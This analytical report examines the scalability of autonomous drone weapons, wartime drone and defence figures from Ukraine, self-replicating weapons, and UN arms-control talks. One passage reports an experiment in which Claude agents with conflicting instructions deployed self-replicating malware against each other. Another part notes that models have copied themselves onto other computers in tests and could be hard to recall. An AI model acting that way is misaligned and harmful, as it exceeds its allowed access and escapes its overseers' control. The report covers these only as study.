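1. The number of weapons a force can use at once depends on how many people it has to direct them.
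2. Autonomous weapons need nobody to direct them one by one.
3. Small autonomous weapons would be cheap enough to buy in bulk.
4. A few people could therefore launch thousands or even millions.
5. The harm would rise with the number launched.

### From a talk in Geneva to a film

Russell put this case to governments in 2015, at UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. In a 2022 essay, he recalls that campaigners had mostly warned that autonomous weapons might kill civilians by accident. He came to think this emphasis was a mistake because it distracted from what people could do with the weapons on purpose. He also doubted that moral arguments would move the major powers, so he argued that keeping cheap weapons of mass destruction out of the world was in their own interest. In July 2015, he and his colleagues published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers eventually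 signed.

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, compared autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes almost a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. He called a weapon "scalable" if its owner can increase its effect simply by having more of it.

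The short film *Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. In it, an arms company's chief executive presents a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them, and unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and students. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell compared the weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the same task as often as the hardware allows. He also said that someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were still more effective, and that autonomy becomes necessary only when an attacker wants to use tens of thousands.

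In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), Russell again distinguished small numbers of autonomous weapons from large swarms. He expected that a small number of home-made weapons might raise the casualties of a terrorist attack from tens to hundreds, while large swarms could cause tens of thousands and eventually millions. He estimated that a million devices a few centimetres across would fit in a shipping container.

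### Kallenborn's classification

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) is a study for a US Air Force research centre. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning, and another researcher had found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list particular types of weapon and give no way to judge a new one. Others define the term by effect, which would include large conventional bombs and the airliners used on 11 September 2001.

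Kallenborn found three reasons why people treat weapons of mass destruction as special. They can kill very large numbers of people, they cannot spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation.

He argued that drone swarms meet the first condition because an owner can add drones until the swarm passes any threshold. Only armed, fully autonomous swarms also meet the second. Their software would have to tell a rifle from a rake, and a soldier from a farmer carrying a rifle, and he thought it could not do this reliably in the near future. No swarm meets the third condition, since drones use ordinary bullets and explosives. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are the only swarms that are weapons of mass destruction.

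The first condition does little to support this conclusion, because enough artillery shells would meet it too. The classification rests mainly on the second, which depends on the state of the technology. Kallenborn accepts that future software might distinguish soldiers from civilians. Russell and his ally Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, worry about weapons that select their victims accurately. War on the Rocks quotes Tegmark's warning that a million drones from one truck could kill a chosen category of people and leave everyone else unharmed. Better recognition would make that weapon more dangerous while weakening Kallenborn's reason for classing it with nuclear and biological weapons. Kallenborn mentions genocide as a possible use, but his test doesn't account for it.

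Kallenborn also found that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes the attack would succeed, and guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming or nets might stop a swarm. One count found 537 counter-drone systems on the market, while there is little protection against a nuclear explosion. Yet he expects swarms to be highly effective against crowds and infantry. Both can be true because a terrorist may need only one success, while a government that relies on deterrence has to convince an enemy who has had years to prepare.

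One reader of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed and suggested that small states could use drones to threaten overwhelming retaliation. That would be plausible if cities remained as badly protected as Kallenborn assumes.

### How many people a drone force needs

Landmines need nobody to direct them, and Kallenborn describes them as a very simple kind of autonomous weapon. Armies have laid them in enormous numbers, but a mine stays where someone put it and harms only those who come to it, while Russell's weapon would search for its victims.

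The war in Ukraine has shown that a force can use millions of drones even with human pilots, because one FPV pilot can use up several in a day. If each pilot flew ten a day on 200 days of the year, 5,000 pilots could use ten million. The total number of people needed is certainly larger, since others have to carry and prepare the drones. The need for pilots has not kept the yearly total low, but it does limit how many drones can attack at the same time.

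In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn explains that a security guard can watch about 50 video feeds of empty corridors, but nobody could follow nearly as many drones in a battle. Autonomy would remove this limit, but if one autonomous drone in a swarm mistakes a civilian for a soldier and shares the mistake, 10,000 drones may act on it.

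But a drone force needs other people besides pilots. Russell says in his 2016 article that autonomous weapons would require no support personnel, which seems too strong. Someone has to store the drones, keep their batteries charged and take them to the launch site. If preparing each drone took one person a minute, preparing a million would keep 50 people busy for about six weeks.

Machines could do some of this work, but fitting a million devices into one shipping container would be difficult. A 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, so each device would have 67 cubic centimetres, little more than the volume of an egg, with no space left for launching equipment. Russell wrote in 2022 that the necessary electronics and batteries then required a quadcopter about 50 cm across. If each needed a space 50 cm square and 15 cm high, a container would hold fewer than 1,800, and a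 million would fill about 560 containers. Smaller chips could greatly reduce that number.

A few people could launch a million drones only after many others had built, packed and moved them. That is still a serious change, because a ruler who wants to massacre civilians has always needed thousands of soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. Factory workers might not know what the drones were for, and Russell points out that the drones could not be bribed or swayed by pleas for mercy.

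Ukraine and Russia have not tested full autonomy on this scale, since people still pilot most small drones or at least choose their targets. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* attributes this to the demands of the battlefield, where the software would have to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who is willing to kill anyone could use much simpler software. The slow arrival of autonomous weapons at the front is therefore weak evidence that a weapon for use against civilians is far away.

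### Scharre's reply and the question of cost

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he calls it effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he found questionable or "completely fanciful":

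- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in January 2018, and a blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces parts of their reply. They called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. This example showed that governments would buy small lethal drones, but not that they would make them autonomous, because an operator guides the Switchblade.

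Russell was right that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones. Ukraine and Russia now build them in numbers that few people expected in 2017. But Scharre has been right so far about their purpose, because both armies build them to fight each other rather than to wipe out cities.

The film's palm-sized weapon has not appeared either. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy or useful. Six years later, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* still describes fitting the necessary parts into a small airframe as unfinished work. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that a wartime crash project could produce the weapon in less than two years. No country is known to have tried such a project,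 so the weapon's absence doesn't disprove his estimate.

The film's manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of drones could kill half a city. That sum would buy about 56,000 Ukrainian FPV drones, which are larger than the film's and cost $448 each. If nobody defended the city and 80% of the drones each hit a different person, they would kill about 45,000 people, so the boast would hold only for a city of about 90,000 or fewer. A million such drones would cost $448 million, about as much as 50 new American tanks at the $9 million each that Russell cites in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. Dozens of governments could afford that. Full autonomy might raise the price, as Kallenborn expects it would for more sophisticated swarms.

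Few terrorist groups could pay for a million drones or hide the work of assembling them. Scharre accepts that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell told Breaking Defense that the barrier is mass production, and that no spy agency could find everyone who makes a few drones. Both therefore expect small attacks, but they disagree about whether a group could get huge numbers of drones from someone else. Russell's evidence is the Kargu, a Turkish drone that its maker has advertised as able to attack autonomously. According to the UN, it reached armed groups in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo.

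### Total output and a single attack

The largest drone attacks so far involved fewer than 2,000 drones. Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Ukraine's biggest attack came on the night of 16 November, when Russia said it had intercepted 1,336 drones, about 5% of the number Ukraine claims to make in a day.

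The comparison is imperfect, because most of the drones Ukraine makes are short-range FPVs that cannot reach Moscow. But long-range attacks are also growing more slowly than Russell describes. Russia counted 992 drones in Ukraine's largest attack in June and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia says record 1,214 Ukrainian drones struck 20 regions overnight*, 1,110 on 20 September and 1,214 on 29 October. From June to November the record rose by about 35%, a rate at which it would double roughly every 12 months. At that pace, it would take more than nine years for a single attack to reach a million drones.

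Such a forecast is very rough, and an army that wanted a bigger attack could save up its drones. Neither side has done this on a large scale, probably because it needs the drones now and gains from striking every week. A government planning one surprise attack would have no such reason to use up its stock beforehand.

Russia and Ukraine mostly send these long-range drones along preplanned routes to fixed targets, such as oil depots and power stations. People can therefore launch more than a thousand weapons in a night without autonomous target selection. Autonomy matters to Russell's argument only when the weapons have to find people or vehicles for themselves.

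### Whether defences can keep up

The manufacturer in the film claims that nothing can stop his tiny drones. Scharre called this idea a "farce" and argued that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat them. In 2017 Russell knew of no effective countermeasure to large swarms, though he had said in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* that he expected people to develop some, such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones.

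Ukraine's General Staff publishes how many of Russia's long-range attack drones its forces shoot down or jam. The figures below come from two UA.News articles, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) for October and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* for November.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | All drones stopped |
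|---|---|---|---|
| October | 66% | 89% | 75% |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | 83% |

These are one side's claims, and the November figures include decoys, which the October ones apparently leave out. The figures still suggest that Scharre was right to expect good defences against at least this kind of drone. They also show Russia adapting. Its jet-powered drones, which fly much faster than the older models, made up almost 60% of those it launched in the November week. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine failed to stop 255 jets and only about 70 other drones. Ukraine was adapting too, since the share of jets that got past its defences fell from about a third in October to less than a quarter in that week.

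How much larger numbers help an attacker depends on what limits the defence. If defenders stop a fixed share p of N drones, the number that get through is

N(1 − p)

and doubling the attack doubles the hits. If they can stop only a fixed number C in one night, because they run out of missiles or crews, the number is

N − C

whenever N is larger than C. Suppose that C is 1,300. An attack by 1,600 drones then leaves 300, but an attack by 3,200 leaves 1,900, more than six times as many. This second case is the reason militaries are interested in launching many cheap drones together.

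The published figures do not show how large a drone attack Ukraine can handle. On the night of 28 November its forces stopped 101 of 140 drones, a smaller share than for the whole week. Two-thirds of the drones were jet-powered, so in attacks of this size the type of drone probably matters more than the number.

If a million drones attacked at once and defenders stopped 83% of them, 170,000 would still get through. No country has shown that it can stop hundreds of thousands of drones in one attack. Kallenborn cites a computer model in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and probably hit it four times, though jamming could reduce the number of hits significantly.

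Jamming would work less well against Russell's weapons, which have no link to a pilot. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy, as Kallenborn says. Defenders could still jam the messages between drones in a swarm. Drones that searched for targets separately would not have this weakness, but they would fall outside Kallenborn's definition of a swarm, which requires the drones to communicate. He says, however, that his conclusion could extend to any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties.

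Cost may decide who wins a long contest. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* describes the United States spending millions of dollars to intercept drones that cost tens of thousands, an expense no defender could sustain against large numbers. Interceptor drones could make defence cheaper than attack. If an interceptor cost a tenth as much as its target and each success took three, defence would cost 30% as much as attack. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn thinks that cheap autonomous weapons may also favour defenders because a defensive weapon may not have to move and its owner knows the ground in advance.

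But the attacker chooses where to strike, and Russell told Crowder that defensive swarms would have to be in position almost everywhere an attack might come. Suppose an enemy has 10,000 small drones and could send them against any of 20 cities. A defender who needs two interceptors per drone, and cannot move them between cities in time, must buy 400,000. Defence would be cheaper only if each interceptor cost less than a fortieth as much as a drone.

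Ukraine's experience doesn't settle this, because Russian long-range drones fly for hours over defended territory, where many crews get a chance to shoot at them. Small drones released at the edge of a city would give almost no warning. But their short range forces the attacker to bring them close, and one commenter on the LessWrong post argued that border guards would have a reasonable chance of finding whole truckloads. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, which used smuggled drones, shows that trucks can get through at least once, but not that hundreds of containers could.

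### How much harm each drone does

More drones cause more harm, but so far each long-range drone has killed few people on average. Russia launched 6,473 of these drones at Ukraine in October 2026. Russian strikes killed 534 civilians that month, according to a headline in *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), on the news site h.ua. Even if the drones had caused all of those deaths, that would be one death for every 12 launched, and Russia was also using missiles and well over a thousand aerial bombs a week. The record Russian attack in May killed 24 people in Kyiv.

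These drones attack buildings and infrastructure, while Russell's would look for people, so the numbers are weak evidence of how many his would kill. Small piloted drones at the front are a closer comparison. They cause most of the war's casualties, but only a few at a time, and pilots pick out the soldiers they attack.

In a city, the harm would probably rise more slowly than the number of drones, because people would go indoors after the first explosions and several drones might attack the same person. Commenters on the LessWrong post also object that an attacker who wants to kill indiscriminately has cheaper methods, such as bombing a city or destroying its water supply. The author replies that drones can threaten far more people for the same weight of weapons. That advantage would matter most to a government that wanted to hide its preparations or lacked an air force.

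Russell also argues in his 2022 essay that the first nuclear explosion in a war would cross an obvious threshold, whereas an attacker could go from ten drone casualties to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing one. The war in Ukraine fits that description fairly well. Drone production has grown severalfold since 2024, but no government seems to have treated any stage of this growth as the arrival of a weapon of mass destruction.

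## What self-copying would add to a military threat

In Russell's argument, someone still has to build the million drones, and an enemy or an embargo can interfere in the meantime. A weapon that copied itself would remove that obstacle. Since the late 1990s, writers have argued that self-copying could let small groups cause mass destruction and let a lightly armed country arm itself very quickly. They have also argued that nobody could recall such a weapon, and that the country whose industry copied itself fastest could dominate the rest.

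### Mass destruction from knowledge alone

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many".

Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while chemical and biological programmes had usually needed large facilities. Governments ran most of that work. Companies were developing the new technologies for sale, so he expected the knowledge to spread widely. If a weapon could copy itself, an individual with the right knowledge would need neither a large plant nor rare materials. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

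For self-copying to add to a military threat, the design has to travel as information, common materials have to be enough to make copies, and a small group has to be able to make the first working one. Some software already meets all three conditions. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, mentions the "I love you" virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila and disabled machines around the world.

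Physical machines do not meet the last condition. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, another reply, observed that nobody had built von Neumann's self-replicating machine in the half century since he described it. That is still true of machines that start from raw materials. If the first unit has to be anything like NASA's 100-ton lunar seed, its makers will need a large facility to build it.

However, this obstacle protects the world only until someone overcomes it. Unlike someone who steals a drone, a thief who steals a working replicator can make more without understanding how it works. Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology* quotes a column by Gregor Wolbring, who expected nanotechnological and synthetic-biology weapons to spread beyond their inventors because copying them would be easier than making a nuclear weapon. Joy's claim is therefore more convincing about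 people who obtain an existing self-copying weapon than about those who try to build the first one.

In 2000, Joy thought that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and might not be feasible. Brown and Duguid compared such forecasts to those of R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would power homes and cars and dismissed the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail". But they also wrote that computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, which is no longer true. Neither side's record is a good guide to when a self-copying machine might appear.

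### Small stocks and sudden surges

Governments judge their rivals' military strength partly by counting missiles, ships and aircraft. These counts would be much less informative if a small stock of weapons could multiply within days.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, examined the military consequences of self-copying in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper. He supposed that molecular machines could copy themselves in about 15 minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of materials or energy, which might take only hours, and then build a second set of machines to make the weapons. The whole build-up could take as little as a day. Each generation of delay would roughly halve the number of weapons a country had relative to its rival.

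If both sides double in a time T and one starts a time D earlier, its advantage while both are still growing is

2^(D/T)

The effect of a delay therefore depends entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week head start | Time to grow from 1% of the final force to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Limited only by materials and energy | 100 minutes |
| One day | 128 to 1 | 6.6 days |
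| One week | 2 to 1 | 6.6 weeks |
| One year | 1.01 to 1 | 6.6 years |

The last column shows how much warning a country would get if it noticed its rival's build-up at 1% of the final size. It would have less than two hours to understand what was happening and respond if the rival were building Gubrud's machines. If the rival had a robot industry that doubles about once a year, the country would have years, and losing a week would hardly matter.

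Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to explain why fast replication would be dangerous. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one. A country that expected to lose a race might start early and in secret. Once its rivals noticed, it would have a reason to attack before they caught up. A dominant power that saw a challenger growing quickly would have a similar reason to attack it.

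The lead would also be temporary, which adds to the pressure. If both sides have equal resources, they eventually reach the same ceiling, and the head start stops mattering. A country that started an hour earlier would reach the ceiling about an hour before its rival caught up.

Gubrud thought the danger would be greatest at sea and in space, where opposing forces could mix. The more machines each side had, the closer the nearest enemy would be and the less time either side would have to react. One side could attack everywhere at once, while the other's warning signals took time to spread. Dense networks of small sensors might also find the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike.

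Nuclear deterrence is the main reason to doubt that countries would rush to attack. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig explains that neither side gains from striking first if the other can absorb the blow and retaliate with devastating force. A country that could retaliate this way wouldn't need to match every doubling of its rival's weapons. Gubrud also expected nuclear weapons to deter attacks until the new machines were highly refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then.

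But Gubrud also argued that replicating machines could eventually weaken deterrence. They could dig shelters for whole populations, build huge numbers of interceptors, and infiltrate an enemy's weapons with insect-sized sabotage devices. The threatened country could respond by building more nuclear weapons. He estimated that China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology, which would be fast enough to counter a slow build-up but far too slow to counter one that took a day.

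A small stock of weapons does not prove that a country has peaceful intentions. In *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army*, the think tank RethinkX notes that car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. It argues that a country with millions of working robots would already have an army in reserve, and could enlarge it as quickly as robots built more robots. RethinkX probably underestimates the work of conversion, because a warehouse robot has no armour, weapon or military software. A robot workforce of that size would also be hard to hide.

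Molecular manufacturing might be easier to conceal. *Systems of Mass Disruption*, published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, expects advanced nanotechnology to give weapons of mass destruction fewer visible signs and more powerful payloads. An earlier IEET article, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, predicts that countries able to make everything they need would trade less and have less reason to stay on good terms. They would then have cheap weapons and one important reason not to use them would be weaker. No such countries exist yet, however, and trade is only one of the things that keep governments at peace.

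### Why nobody might be able to recall it

A commander can end a drone attack by ordering the drones to return, stopping deliveries or waiting for the batteries to run down. None of this would work on machines that each carried complete instructions for copying themselves and found their own materials. Freitas and Merkle trace warnings about runaway machines back to the 1910s and quote a story in which automatic factories send out search teams for the last scraps of raw material.

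A recall that missed even one unit would only delay the growth, as an incomplete attack would. If a copying error kept that unit from responding to the command, its copies would probably not respond either. The recall would then have removed all the other machines that were competing with them for materials.

Larger populations offer more chances for such an error. Growing from one unit to N takes N − 1 acts of copying, so if a fraction u of them introduces an undetected error, the expected number of errors is

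u(N − 1)

If one copy in a billion is faulty, a population of a million machines would probably contain no errors, while a population of a trillion would have accumulated about a thousand. Most of these errors would have no effect or would leave the machine unable to reproduce. An error would matter only if it disabled the stop command and left copying intact.

A careful designer could make copying errors extremely rare by having machines check their instructions against a reference before using them. There is no comparable guarantee that living organisms will copy themselves accurately. AI agents differ from both because they can deliberately change their methods and pass the changes on.

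Even identical copies may turn against each other. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran three instances of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. The researchers had set up the conflict, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere, but it shows that copies won't necessarily cooperate if their instructions differ.

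Brown and Duguid thought that people could usually stop a replicator by changing its surroundings. They give the example of an Australasian seaweed that has spread off France and California, where it has few predators. Unlike the native seaweeds there, people threatened by a replicator can organise against it. They have controlled diseases through sanitation and health rules, and can disconnect computers from a network. Brown and Duguid also quote the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments.

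Merkle's point is a good reason not to fear that a laboratory machine will escape and overrun the world. It is less reassuring about a weapon, because a designer would try to make it work where its victims live. Changing those surroundings to stop the weapon may itself harm the victims. For example, a company can stop a worm by shutting down its computers, but then it can't use them. Brown and Duguid acknowledge this difficulty, noting that DDT killed malaria-carrying insects but did long-term damage to other species.

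A replicating weapon can therefore probably be stopped, but the people it attacks may have to do most of the work. Its maker could sign a peace treaty and still be unable to end the attack. Stuxnet's stop date shows that a maker can build in a way to stop the weapon, but it has to work in every copy.

### The country whose industry doubles fastest

A country could also gain from replication without releasing any self-copying weapon, if its automated industry grew faster than anyone else's. Binder calculates that if output doubled about once a year, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. It could use that industry to make shells or drones, and would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A small country could then have far more firepower than a populous one.

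This way of measuring military potential predates robots. According to Binder, American planners who worried about war with the Soviet Union used tables of purchases between industries to study how fast industry could switch back to war production. His own estimates also rely on such tables.

A head start gives a constant ratio, because both countries double at the same pace. A shorter doubling time matters more in the long run. If one country doubles in a time T₁ and another in T₂, the first country's size relative to the second is multiplied after a time t by

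2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

Suppose the first country's industry starts at a quarter the size of its rival's but doubles every 12 months, while the rival's doubles every 18. The two are equal after six years, and after 12 years the first country's is four times as large. This assumes that neither country runs short of energy or materials.

Making weapons slows an economy's growth, because a tank cannot build another factory. Binder estimates that an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output, instead of about every 12 if it reinvested everything. After five years, it would be eight times its original size instead of 32 times. A government that eventually wanted the largest possible arsenal might therefore delay making weapons, which would leave it vulnerable in the meantime. Its rivals could not tell from its small arsenal whether it was peaceful or planned to build more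 weapons later.

Gubrud thought it unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead. Developing a technology much earlier than others is very expensive, so even a country that spent heavily would be only a few years ahead. He doubted that a democracy would use those years to attack a large rival without provocation, even if the rival had no nuclear weapons. Margaret Kosal notes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to change the balance of power more radically than nuclear weapons had, but she concludes that their prediction "remains to be realized".

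Automation might weaken the political restraints that Gubrud counted on. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. He compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. *Swords and Shields* argues that removing people from the battlefield could make wars seem less risky and therefore easier to start.

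A lead would still have to be large enough to matter. A country with four times the production could win a long conventional war, but it could not safely attack a nuclear power unless it could prevent retaliation. Gubrud considered a lead of that size implausible, yet he thought fear of one was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. His argument explains why countries might race to automate their industry, but it gives little reason to think one of them would win.

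### Why armed forces might prefer factories

Gubrud dismissed one of the most popular imaginary weapons, a germ that multiplies freely and kills people with particular genes. He thought it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would do little to win a war against an enemy whose weapons no longer needed people. Killing is easy, he wrote, but it is hard "to kill with impunity when your enemy is well armed and numerous".

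Joy suggested that a self-copying weapon could be selective, attacking only one area or one genetically distinct group. But a weapon that damages only its targets can still spread beyond them, as Stuxnet did. A physical replicator would also use up materials wherever it spread, even if it attacked nobody there.

A self-copying weapon that mistook its own side for the enemy would be particularly hard to correct. *Swords and Shields* describes Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away, its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, and operators lost control of it at much shorter distances than expected. Russia could withdraw the vehicles and change the design. If the vehicles had been building their own replacements, each new one would have had the same faults. An enemy who found a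 way to make such machines fire on their own side could use it against every later generation.

Military planners can also get rapid growth by multiplying only the factories, as in Phoenix and Drexler's plan for molecular manufacturing. Nanotechnology Now carries a similar argument about "fabricators", hypothetical molecular machines that could build more fabricators only with extensive outside help. One fabricator would take thousands of years to build something large enough to see, so its owner would need enormous numbers of them. Their number could grow exponentially, but the owner could stop the growth by withholding help.

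A self-replicating weapon has to carry the equipment it uses to copy itself. If that equipment made up 90% of the weapon's weight, an army would need ten times as much material to field the same weight of sensors, engines and explosives as it would with ordinary weapons. That might be worthwhile if the material were free and close to the target, but an army with a factory behind the lines can leave the tools there and send only the weapons to the front.

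A replicator that depends on its targets may also run out of them. Brown and Duguid write that the first lesson for a new virus is "Don't be too efficient", because a virus that kills its hosts too quickly can't keep spreading. They compare this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if it is too weak and blows its fuel apart if it is too strong. But a nuclear bomb is a reaction of the second kind, so the comparison is less reassuring than they intended. If a weapon died out quickly, the people it had not yet reached would be safe, but that would not deter someone who wanted only one devastating attack.

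For a government trying to force concessions, the lack of control would be a more serious drawback. An enemy has little reason to surrender if the attack will continue anyway. A government that had released an uncontrollable replicator couldn't offer to stop it in negotiations, as it could with bombers.

These objections apply best to a government that has good factories, expects to win and cares what happens afterwards. They apply less to a government facing defeat, or to the "extreme individuals" Joy feared, who might have no factory and no interest in controlling the result. The Soviet Union's work on contagious disease agents also shows that governments have not always been so cautious.

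### Drones, machines, organisms and software

The four claims require different capabilities, so each applies to some kinds of system more than others. In the table, "machines" means devices that would build complete copies of themselves from raw materials.

| System | Can knowledge replace large facilities? | Could a small stock hide a surge? | Would it be hard to recall? | Could faster copying bring an industrial lead? | Missing capability |
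|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Only for small numbers, using bought parts | Partly; a country could store drones or expand its factories | No; drones run out of power and cannot replace themselves | Only if the factories could also build more factories | Making another drone, including its motors and chips |
| Machines | Not for the first maker; perhaps for someone who obtained a seed | Yes, if they doubled within days or weeks | Yes, if they needed no outside parts or signals | Yes, if they could also make useful goods | Making every part from local materials, especially chips |
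| Organisms | Partly; contagion reduces the amount needed, but not the expertise | Yes, though most of the growth would follow release | Yes, once the disease was spreading widely | No | Reliable control over who becomes infected |
| AI software | Partly; anyone can download some models, but they need suitable computers | Yes, if enough computers were within reach | Yes, if each copy carried its own model and found new hosts | Not by itself; copying software does not make more chips | Surviving and spreading on defended networks for long periods |

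Organisms can already multiply but are hard to control, so better control would make them more attractive as weapons without making them spread any faster. Drones and other machines lack the ability to reproduce. AI software is closest to having everything it needs, because models have already installed working copies of themselves on other computers in tests. But a million copies would have to share whatever chips they could reach, and a country that wanted more chips would have to build them.

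## Rules and verification: counting weapons, factories or seeds

A treaty that allows each side 1,000 missiles can work because the number grows only when somebody builds more. If the same limit applied to machines that doubled in number every week, a side that decided to cheat could have a million in about ten weeks. Existing treaties ban disease agents outright and have mostly limited warships and missiles by number. Governments have not agreed on either approach for autonomous drones, and no arms control treaty covers software that copies itself.

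### Bans and limits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or keeping disease agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. Quantity matters only as evidence of intent. A vaccine laboratory can justify keeping a few vials of anthrax bacteria more easily than a few tons. But a small stock of something that copies itself is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a state could keep only the vials and grow the rest shortly before an attack.

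The convention also has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies.

Limits on numbers suit weapons that are large and slow to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. A similar limit on small drones would be much easier to break. Ukraine's factories could make a million in just over five weeks at the rate the country claims, and it could store them in ordinary warehouses.

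### Rules on how weapons choose targets

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. As revised in 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. This approval covers a type of weapon, however many the military buys. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike.

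The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or to stop or request further instructions if it can't. A machine that kept copying itself beyond anyone's control could hardly meet that condition. But the directive exempts cyber weapons, so it doesn't apply to computer worms.

Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign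 groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

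The conference's president, Julien Thoeni, said that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The experts now have two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is some progress, since they were previously asked only to draft elements of an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. But the states that prevented a commitment to binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

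Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that looked ahead to "future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an agreement. Such resolutions are not binding.

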